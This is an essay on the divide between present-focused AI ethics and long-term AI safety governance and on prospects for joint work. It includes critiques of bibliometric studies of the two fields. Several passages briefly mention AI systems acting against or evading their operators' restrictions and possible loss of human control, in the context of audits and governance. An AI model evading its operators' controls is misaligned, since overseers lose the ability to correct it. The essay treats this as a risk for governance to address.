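# Joint Work Between Present-Focused Social Good and Long-Term AI Governance

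## What the two agendas are and where they differ

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that societies use to steer how developers build artificial intelligence and how people use it. The field has two broad agendas. The present-focused agenda is work to reduce the harms and spread the benefits of AI for the people it affects now, in areas such as bias, jobs, children's safety, privacy, health and access. The long-term agenda is work to govern advanced AI, whenever it arrives, so that it does not cause catastrophe or lasting loss of human control. People from the two agendas often lobby the same legislatures about the same companies, but for about a decade they have also argued, sometimes bitterly, over which problems deserve attention. Whether they should work together depends a good deal on what they disagree about.

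### A hiring rule and a testing rule

Crawford and Calo (2016), in a comment in *Nature*, listed hiring among the decisions that AI systems already guided, along with loans, medical diagnosis and legal advice. Illinois has since regulated employers' use of AI in job interviews through the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act. A fuller rule might require employers to let an outsider check whether the software rejects women or black applicants more often than others with the same qualifications, and to give rejected applicants a reason. Such a rule would benefit this year's applicants, and an inspector could later measure whether the gap in rejections had closed.

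A typical project of the long-term agenda is a rule on testing the most capable models. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, was an early demand for such a rule. Its signatories asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, and any system that followed the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Under this kind of rule, an auditor checks whether a model can do things like help a user make a weapon or act against its operators' instructions. Because these checks take place before anyone has been harmed, a fall in the number of victims can't be used to show that the rule works.

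The present-focused agenda is concerned with AI's benefits, and who gets them, as much as with harms like the one the hiring rule addresses. Crawford and Calo described White House workshop presentations on AI that could spot the skin changes of early-stage cancer or cut the energy costs of data centres, and they noted engineers' hope that AI might help to detect human prejudice. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation, pointed to uses in education and healthcare. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues argue that talk of doom draws attention away from AI's benefits as well as its present harms. The agenda therefore includes projects such as bringing a diagnostic tool to a rural clinic, or a tutoring program to a school that cannot afford tutors.

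The same tool can do both good and harm. Crawford and Calo describe a machine-learning system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended that doctors send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the training data rarely showed them needing further care. Anyone who wants the tool's benefits has to find that fault first.

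### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Most writers on the dispute have called the two sets of problems "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these terms are used for more than one distinction. For example, a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defines near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced. Under these definitions, it is unclear how to classify a hiring program that exists today and shuts a group out of a profession for thirty years.

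The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also misrepresent the timing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may cause significant harm within a decade, if they haven't already. They add that both labels carry a judgement, since "near-term" can suggest that people who work on bias are short-sighted, while "long-term" lets the other side congratulate itself on its foresight.

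An exchange from 2016 shows this confusion. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and used it to argue against the existential risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in his book *Superintelligence*. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that superintelligence was near. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already, but the discussion of dates obscured this. The name "long-term agenda" is a convenient label that can mislead in the same way, because someone who expects dangerous systems next year belongs to that agenda as much as someone who expects them in 2100.

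### Four dimensions and three hard cases

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the single distinction with four:

- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on effects that researchers understand fairly well or on more speculative ones.
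- Extremity: whether to look at effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time. Certainty and extremity have more to do with researchers' motives, and they conflict because researchers who look for the largest effects usually have to accept more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a main cause of the divide.

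They also plot research groups by capability and impact. They place AI Now, a New York institute, in the area covering the immediate effects of current systems. They place the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, mostly in far-reaching effects, across systems at any level of capability. They place their own work in the lasting effects of current and slightly better systems, an area they thought neglected. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives a practical reason to work on that middle ground. It cites the "Collingridge dilemma", which says that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it matures, and that by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. Effects five to fifteen years away may be close enough to foresee and still possible to change.

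AI does not have to be advanced to cause extreme harm. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, gives the example of an autonomous nuclear strike system, where a flawed and fairly stupid AI program would be more likely to kill millions than a superintelligent one.

The dimensions are most useful for problems that neither agenda can claim outright. The table places three of them.

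| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Today's systems for some trades; far better ones for most paid work | Start now, could last for generations | Displacement in particular trades is observable; mass unemployment is a forecast | From hardship in one occupation to a world with little use for human labour |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Current or somewhat better models; no loss of control needed | Immediate once an attack happens | Mostly forecasts and tests of models | From a handful of victims to a pandemic |
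| Concentration of power | Current systems are enough for surveillance and market dominance | Start now, could become permanent | Market shares are measurable; permanent lock-in is speculative | From weak competition to lasting tyranny |

Both agendas include job loss. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024), which criticises doomsday talk, counts the displacement of human creative work among present threats. The pause letter asked whether humanity should "automate away all the jobs". An essay on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, treats the displacement of labour as an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises existential risk indirectly. It argues that a world that has become very unequal, undemocratic and inhospitable to human labour may lock in bad values permanently, and that its governments will be less competent to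 handle other dangers. People focused on present harms and people focused on the long term can therefore want the same unemployment data, though perhaps to inform different policies.

An AI-assisted biological attack belongs on the long-term agenda because of its possible scale. In other respects it is close to present-day concerns, because the attacker is a person, the model need not be superintelligent, and the victims would be people alive today. Regulators have less certain evidence to act on than they do with biased hiring, because they cannot wait for a record of cases to build up.

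Concentration of power is the hardest of the three to assign to one agenda. Bristow and colleagues list power imbalances among the standard concerns of AI ethics. The Future of Humanity Institute essay lists effects that even mundane AI could produce, including markets with fewer and larger firms, cheaper surveillance and repression, and, at the most extreme, robust and possibly global totalitarianism. There is no obvious point between an antitrust case today and that extreme at which the problem passes from one agenda to the other.

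### Whose welfare, what odds, what proof

Part of the disagreement is moral. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces one strand of the long-term agenda to a principle of equality. If all human lives count equally, future lives arguably count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive now. This argument is the core of longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on future generations deserve great weight in ethics. On that view, an issue matters if it can change the course of civilisation, and much else looks trivial by comparison. Baum notes the irony that the principle behind opposition to racial bias becomes a reason to pass over it. According to Bristow and colleagues, the present-focused agenda leans on egalitarian and prioritarian values, which give special weight to the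 people who are worst off. Someone with those values will work on fairness and social justice whatever the size of the future population.

The moral difference between the two agendas explains only part of their disagreement. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so people who aren't longtermists also have reason to fear it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of eight million of the roughly eight billion people alive today. Some people also work on present harms for reasons unrelated to whose welfare counts. They may think that advanced AI is far off, or that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet.

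The sum does depend on the one-in-a-thousand probability, and the two sides disagree about how to treat probabilities that small. In Baum's account of the long-term outlook, any nonzero chance that AI could take over the world and kill everyone makes the prospect worth attention. Critics object that people assign such probabilities without evidence, so the results of multiplying by them are unfounded too. This is a good objection to precise figures, but it does not show that the true probability is negligible, which would need its own evidence.

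Many critics do make that separate claim. Bristow and colleagues think one root difference may be that people in the long-term camp generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond human control, while their opponents consider this negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how people would divide funding, what regulation they consider proportionate, and whether the other side seems honest, because someone who professes to fear something that seems absurd invites suspicion about their motives. But the dispute is about facts, so views should change as AI develops, and estimates from 2016 of when advanced systems would arrive are weak evidence in 2026.

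Supporters of the two agendas also accept different things as proof. Those on the present-focused side prefer documented harm. Crawford and Calo cite a ProPublica investigation that found black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be mistakenly flagged by the risk scores many American judges used. They also cite a study of the "heat maps" that Chicago police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. The maps made certain people more likely to be targeted by the police and did not reduce crime. Findings like these have a comparison group and a number that others can check. To many critics, forecasts of catastrophe look like fiction by comparison. Writers in Scientific American contrast peer-reviewed scholarship with "imaginary scenarios", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

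People on the long-term side reply that nobody can document a catastrophe of this kind in advance, and that nobody would be left to document an extinction afterwards. They rely instead on arguments about how capable systems would behave, forecasts, and tests of existing models. This evidence is weaker than a measured gap in error rates, but people on the present-focused side use some of the same kind. In their warning about the pneumonia system, Crawford and Calo reason from a software fault to a probable injury and give no count of injured patients. They also complained that researchers had no agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects of systems already in use. Requiring documented harm can therefore also lead people to discount present problems that nobody has yet measured.

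### Two agendas and two research communities

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" are names for research communities that match the two agendas only roughly. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety, or alignment research, goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems of control, and much of the community now consists of people motivated mainly by reducing existential risk. The two communities have largely worked separately, and later researchers have measured this separation.

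Bristow and colleagues find both names misleading. Longtermism is itself an ethical position, and bias is a safety issue for a person whom a biased police system singles out. Members of one community also work on the other's agenda. A safety researcher may test a chatbot that children use this year, and an ethicist may study how today's surveillance could entrench a government for decades. Some people in AI pursue neither agenda. Baum observed that much of the "presentist" faction, his word for those who wanted attention on existing AI, consisted of computer scientists with little interest in social effects, and that some "futurists" mainly wanted to build human-level machines. He proposed instead to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual merit from those who develop it for the good of society.

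### The dispute up to 2023

Baum dates the futurist side to the early days of AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see grand forecasts as embarrassing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* revived the subject in 2014, just as deep learning was bringing AI into everyday products.

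In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, responded in *The New York Times* that fear of superintelligence was a distraction from real problems such as discrimination. Critics have repeated that claim ever since. That October, she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that AI was already in use in hospitals and courtrooms with too little study of its effects. They called for "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects on all parties at every stage from conception to regulation.

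Baum's paper was one of the later attempts to reconcile the two sides. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. They argued that present policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term.

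The quarrel reached the general public in 2023. The pause letter of March drew more than 30,000 signatures. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and that paper's authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In a joint reply on the website of the research institute DAIR (2023), she and her co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

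In May 2023, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was publicly warning about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. Two weeks later, Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), does not mention bias, jobs or any other present harm.

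*Nature* responded in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which made two main objections. The first was that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both objections concern the effects of talking about extinction, and both could be correct even if the danger is real. Price and Connelly (2023) criticised the editorial on this point in *Nature and the Machines*, arguing that an influential journal should have considered the consequences if its judgement turned out to be mistaken. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers who accepted the extinction risk, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that this risk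 was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

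## Forms of joint work and how common they are

People from the two agendas can ignore each other, quarrel openly as they did in 2023, talk past each other at a shared conference, or work together. Joint work is any project, demand, law or institution that people from both agendas deliberately build or support together. By that definition, two people can do joint work while disagreeing about nearly everything else, so how they handle the disagreement matters a good deal.

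### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four modes of engagement between AI ethics and AI safety, the research communities that roughly match the two agendas. The most hostile is radical confrontation, an effort to discredit the other side. Their examples include people who attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety and people who dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers". Some papers in this mode argue more soberly, for instance that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Such confrontation can be useful because it makes explicit whose evidence counts and who decides which research deserves money. But criticism of an argument easily turns into an attack on the people who make it. Both sides then become less willing to change their views, and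 they lose the common ground they would need to cooperate later.

Disengagement means refusing to address the substance of the dispute. A researcher might dismiss the dispute as community drama and say that the technical work comes first. This keeps attention on concrete results and can protect a laboratory's funding from political quarrels. But if researchers who disengage wrongly believe that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist, or that everyone in AI ethics thinks AI can't do much, they have no occasion to learn otherwise and may pass the mistake on to a government that asks for advice.

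In compartmentalized coexistence, the two communities share a venue or a project but divide up the work, with one handling fairness and the other alignment, and nobody asks how the pieces interact. For example, the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) draws both communities, but Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, pointed out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruited mainly through the 2026 conference. Interviewees appreciated such venues but felt that the community still leaned towards safety. One said that the safety groups "have money and presence", and another that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this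 year".

Coexistence lets groups with very different outlooks form a broad coalition and show regulators a united front. Its main drawback is that nobody takes charge of problems that lie between the two fields, such as toxic-speech filters, some of which tend to bias a language model against marginalised groups. Each community may also reinvent tools that the other already has, or cite the other's concerns as cover without changing its own work.

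Critical bridging is collaboration that states openly where the two sides disagree and works on the problems they share. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, comes close to a model of it. In April 2025 one team published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and another published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change of the kind that electricity brought. Members of both teams then spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The essay, published that November, sets out what both teams accept and notes their remaining differences point by point. They jointly recommend that developers of the most capable models disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors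 evaluate systems during and after training, and that governments strengthen whistleblower protection and build their own technical expertise.

The essay is an imperfect example, because the teams disagree mainly about how fast and how far AI will develop, and neither represents people who work on bias or labour conditions. Bridging also takes time, and a text that both sides can sign may be weaker than what either would have demanded alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging but concede that it might sometimes dilute governance, and they leave aside cases where the two sides' goals are incompatible.

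### Problems, communities and worldviews

"Bridging" can mean three things, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for only one of them. They want researchers to bridge problems by finding challenges that both fields face and working on them together. Bridging communities would mean building lasting links between people, for example through joint doctoral programmes or shared standards of peer review. Bridging worldviews would mean reconciling the moral and political values behind each side's priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether bridging communities or worldviews is feasible, and they doubt that it is always desirable, since a forced synthesis could dilute lines of research that do better apart.

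Problems are the easiest of the three to bridge, since two researchers can write a paper on auditing together without changing employers or ethical views. Communities are harder to bridge, although 77 of the 93 people Bo and colleagues surveyed identified with more than one research area, which suggests that the field is fairly open. The technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those in governance or in sociotechnical work, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. One interviewee said that even finding the right people in the other field was hard. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmark scores described having to "shoehorn in" questions the student cared about while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Most of the sample came from a conference meant for both communities,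 so researchers elsewhere may well be more isolated.

The two teams behind the *Asterisk* essay have tried to connect their worldviews. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another, so combining parts of both worldviews risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The *AI 2027* team, for example, keeps asking them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only to someone who already holds the *AI 2027* worldview. They conclude that common ground on policy is more important than shared beliefs.

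People can still study a clash of worldviews together without resolving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a critical bridging project that involved no policy, in which 22 forecasters and subject experts together examined their disagreement about the risk that AI poses to humanity this century.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

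Two parties can also support the same measure while leaving their reasons out of the agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) called this an "incompletely theorized agreement." He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges can rule a police search unlawful even if one cares about privacy and the other about limiting state power.

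Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed that the two sides in AI policy do the same when two conditions hold. First, the disagreement must be relatively intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because the parties lack the time to reason it through. Second, the two sides must share a practical problem that needs urgent attention. Both conditions could hold for scientific uncertainty as well as moral disputes, so the approach would cover people who disagree about whether anyone will build uncontrollable AI and people who disagree about how much weight to give future generations.

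Stix and Maas give the example of norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. People focused on present harms might want more caution because criminals could exploit the work or because it could harm vulnerable people. People focused on the long term might want it because they worry about where the open development of advanced systems will lead. Both groups could accept the same review before publication. Stix and Maas mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent for this type of agreement.

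The idea resembles Rawls's overlapping consensus, and the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) presents the two side by side as ways around an impasse on deep questions. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1989) asked how a constitutional regime can keep the allegiance of citizens whose moral outlooks differ. He answered that they can still agree on one political conception of justice. Stix and Maas see broad similarities, but the two kinds of agreement differ in scope. A conception of justice is abstract and applies to many questions, whereas an incompletely theorized agreement may cover a single rule. People who want the same audit for different reasons therefore need to agree on less than Rawls's citizens do, but their agreement on audits gives them no guidance on the next question.

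Stix and Maas admit that this makes such agreements brittle. Parties who never discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends, and a change in the technology could split them without warning. For instance, if the audit covers only models the public can use, it may satisfy people concerned with present users, while those concerned with dangerous systems inside a laboratory may come to think it does not address their concern.

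They also describe incompletely theorized agreements as a stopgap. Two groups that rush to agree on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. Recommending such an agreement also assumes that AI policy is urgent and the underlying dispute intractable, which some people would contest.

Finally, Stix and Maas warn against vague agreements. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, separated agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. Abstract agreements are crucial to writing a constitution, but for AI policy Stix and Maas want agreements on particular practices, such as a certification scheme that names the tests a product must pass. If the parties agree only that developers should behave responsibly, they stop debating their principles and still have no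 policy.

An incompletely theorized agreement sets disagreement aside, while critical bridging discusses it openly. In practice, people can combine the two. The *Asterisk* piece presents an agreement on audits, reached for partly different reasons, and states the differences. This makes the agreement somewhat less brittle, because each team knows in advance where the other will disagree. But a group that has a week to comment on a bill may not have time to discuss every difference.

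### Three historical cases

Stix and Maas use three earlier technologies to argue that unity is beneficial. Their example of division is nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2003, the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly about what it could achieve, which left people with a lasting, oversimplified picture of the field. Stix and Maas regard this as a missed opportunity to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

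The two examples of cooperation turned out better. In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar, in California, to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The meeting followed fears that the technique might create new infectious diseases. Many people regard it as a landmark, and its openness may have improved the political discussion that followed. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists worked together to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. They maintained broad agreement on concrete goals, framed the ethical issues for the public, and built links with American policymakers and Soviet scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

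Three chosen cases can't show that unity caused the results, because they can't rule out other explanations. Stix and Maas are cautious, writing that division "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's troubles, and they name no nanotechnology policy that failed because of it. At Asilomar, the scientists were largely setting rules for their own laboratories, which is much easier than regulating companies that object. The missile treaty needed two governments that each wanted it, and the scientists' links to officials may have helped more than their consensus did. The kind of problem could also explain both the unity and the results, since experts agree more readily about problems that have a fairly clear answer, and such problems are easier to legislate on.

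The cases also fit the proposal imperfectly. The scientists who opposed missile defence developed a common understanding of nuclear deterrence and taught it to policymakers, so their agreement rested on a shared theory rather than on putting their reasons aside. The people at Asilomar were worried about much the same hazards. Neither group had to unite people who feared different things and distrusted each other's motives, as joint work in AI policy would. At most, the cases suggest that experts who agree can be influential.

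### How many papers bridge the divide

To count how often each mode occurs in research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. For AI ethics, they used the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

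GPT-6 Luna, a relatively cheap language model from OpenAI, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for engagement and one for integration. The engagement score measures how much a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, and a paper whose central topic is the relationship gets 4. The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that stays within its own field's framing, or treats the other field purely as an opponent, gets 1, and one that builds a method or proposal to serve both gets 4. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, and the four combinations of low and high correspond to the four modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

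| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement thus accounts for 95.4% of the papers. The mode is defined as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but the scores record only an absence of engagement, so they don't show how many of these papers reflect a refusal. A paper on bias in credit scoring that never mentions AI safety scores low on both scales, even if its authors would be glad to talk to a safety researcher. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Most research is narrow, and it is hard to say whether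 95.4% is unusual without the same count for another pair of neighbouring fields.

Coexistence has a similar mismatch. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as an appearance of unity with little real integration, yet a paper needs a high integration score to be classified as coexistence, so it must argue that the two fields' concerns are connected. Such papers are arguably closer to joint work than the name suggests. Together with the bridging papers, they total 131, or 3.7%.

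The model's scores are also less reliable than the final figures imply. The two researchers checked them by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 that it had classed as disengaged. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, conventionally considered moderate and fair respectively. The researchers then read the model's rationale wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if they found the rationale convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of those changes were no doubt right, since a human reader can miss a passage in a long paper. But the revised scores were no longer independent of the model, so the earlier, lower figures are the better guide to its reliability.

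The sample of 100 disengaged papers is small, too. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, the error rate among all 3,373 disengaged papers could still be about 3%, or roughly 100 papers, which is more than the whole bridging group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work that describes itself as "sociotechnical AI safety", which they call a natural candidate for bridging. The true number of bridging papers could therefore be two or three times 59, though still a small share of the literature.

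With these doubts in mind, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, and safety papers were nearly twice as likely to bridge the two fields. Confrontational ethics authors seem to know the safety field's subjects. In their papers, 30% of the risks and remedies came from the safety side's list, compared with 39% in bridging ethics papers and 17% in disengaged ones.

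Bridging papers tend to take a technique from AI safety, such as training a model on human preferences, and apply it to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with technical robustness, which was the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five research areas for more joint work, including evaluation methods and the safety of open models.

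### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration between people rather than the content of papers. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the off-topic ones, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

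The paper's main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within one field. That figure covers the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, yet 51% of these authors are mixed, meaning they work in both fields. It seems odd that so many work in both when so few links cross between them.

The labels are probably the explanation. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as links between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be quite right under their own definitions. If an author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers wrote a paper together, it would count towards both authors' scores. The paper couldn't be both purely safety and purely ethics, so at least one author would become mixed. There could therefore be no links between the two pure groups, and the figure would be 100%.

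So Roytburg and Miller must have sorted people differently in the network than in the table of authors. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own group. These two percentages are exactly consistent with the 83.1% if every link they counted joins two people labelled either "safety" or "ethics", with no third category. They most likely assigned each mixed author to the side that author leans towards. Someone with nine safety papers and one ethics paper would then be mixed in the table and a safety researcher in the network. They may instead have left some mixed authors out. One stray term is enough to make an author "mixed". "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase could put a paper in both.

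On this reading, the two figures are compatible. Many researchers have done some work in the other field, but most of their collaborators share their main interest. The separation is still real, because if the same people had chosen their co-authors at random, only about half of the co-author links would have been between people with the same main interest.

Roytburg and Miller's other well-known figure is weaker. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of all bridging connections. The table behind this claim is about authors instead. It shows that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher run through the 5% of authors with the most collaborators, which is not a measure of direct collaboration. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. Nearly all of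 the concentration therefore comes from a general feature of co-author networks, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

The distances between researchers are not dramatic either. Within five steps along such chains, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected, so by this measure ethics researchers are, if anything, further from each other than from safety researchers.

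### What co-authorship leaves out

Both measurements cover academic papers, but most of the joint work that could change a law takes other forms, such as drafting amendments, giving evidence to committees, signing letters and lending each other staff. Many of the people who do this work, such as union officials, members of parents' groups and legislative aides, never publish at a machine learning conference. The *Asterisk* essay, which brought together people with sharply opposed views and produced a list of policies, would not count in either dataset.

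Co-authorship does not reliably show who is politically aligned. Researchers who write a technical paper together may disagree about legislation, while others who support the same bill may avoid writing together because their departments reward different journals. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship is a proxy that misses other kinds of intellectual exchange, and their data also exclude journals, preprints and industry reports. They nonetheless suggest that the split between the communities has carried over into global policy. They illustrate this with two international documents, one weighted towards technical control and the other towards fairness, but do not measure who worked with whom on either. Evidence about political coalitions has to come from bills, letters and campaigns.

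## The arguments for combining the agendas

Most papers in AI ethics and AI safety ignore the other field, but this doesn't show that they should. Advocates of combining the two agendas make four main arguments: that both kinds of harm have the same causes, that present problems grow into future ones, that governments learn from regulating present systems, and that some measures are worth taking whichever side is right. Someone can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and the arguments justify different amounts of joint work.

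### Common causes

A company that races its competitors to release a product has less time to test it. If nobody can hold the company accountable for damage, it also has less reason to test. If only a few companies make the most capable systems, customers and governments have little leverage over them. These conditions could lead a company to sell hiring software that nobody has checked for bias, or to deploy a far more capable system that it cannot control. If so, reducing these pressures and making companies more accountable would reduce both kinds of harm, and people from both agendas have a reason to work on that together.

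Both sides already accept much of this. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that both sides want to address. Both sides also seem to assume that design flaws built into AI now will be harder to fix later. On the long-term side, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes "unsafe development races" and the economic displacement of people among the social conditions that could raise the risk of human extinction.

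Harms with a common cause may still need different remedies. Hiring software can be biased because past hiring was biased, even if its maker has no competitors and answers to a strict regulator. A careful company with no rivals could still lose control of a system if nobody knows how to control it. Reducing concentrated power can also increase competition, since splitting a dominant company into several could speed up the race between them. A coalition that agrees on the causes might therefore fall apart over antitrust.

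Accountability avoids that problem, because making companies answer for their systems doesn't require changing the number of companies. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that the debate should centre on accountability instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Supporters of joint work can agree with much of this. But someone still has to decide what companies are accountable for, and an audit for racial bias won't detect a model that evades its operators' restrictions.

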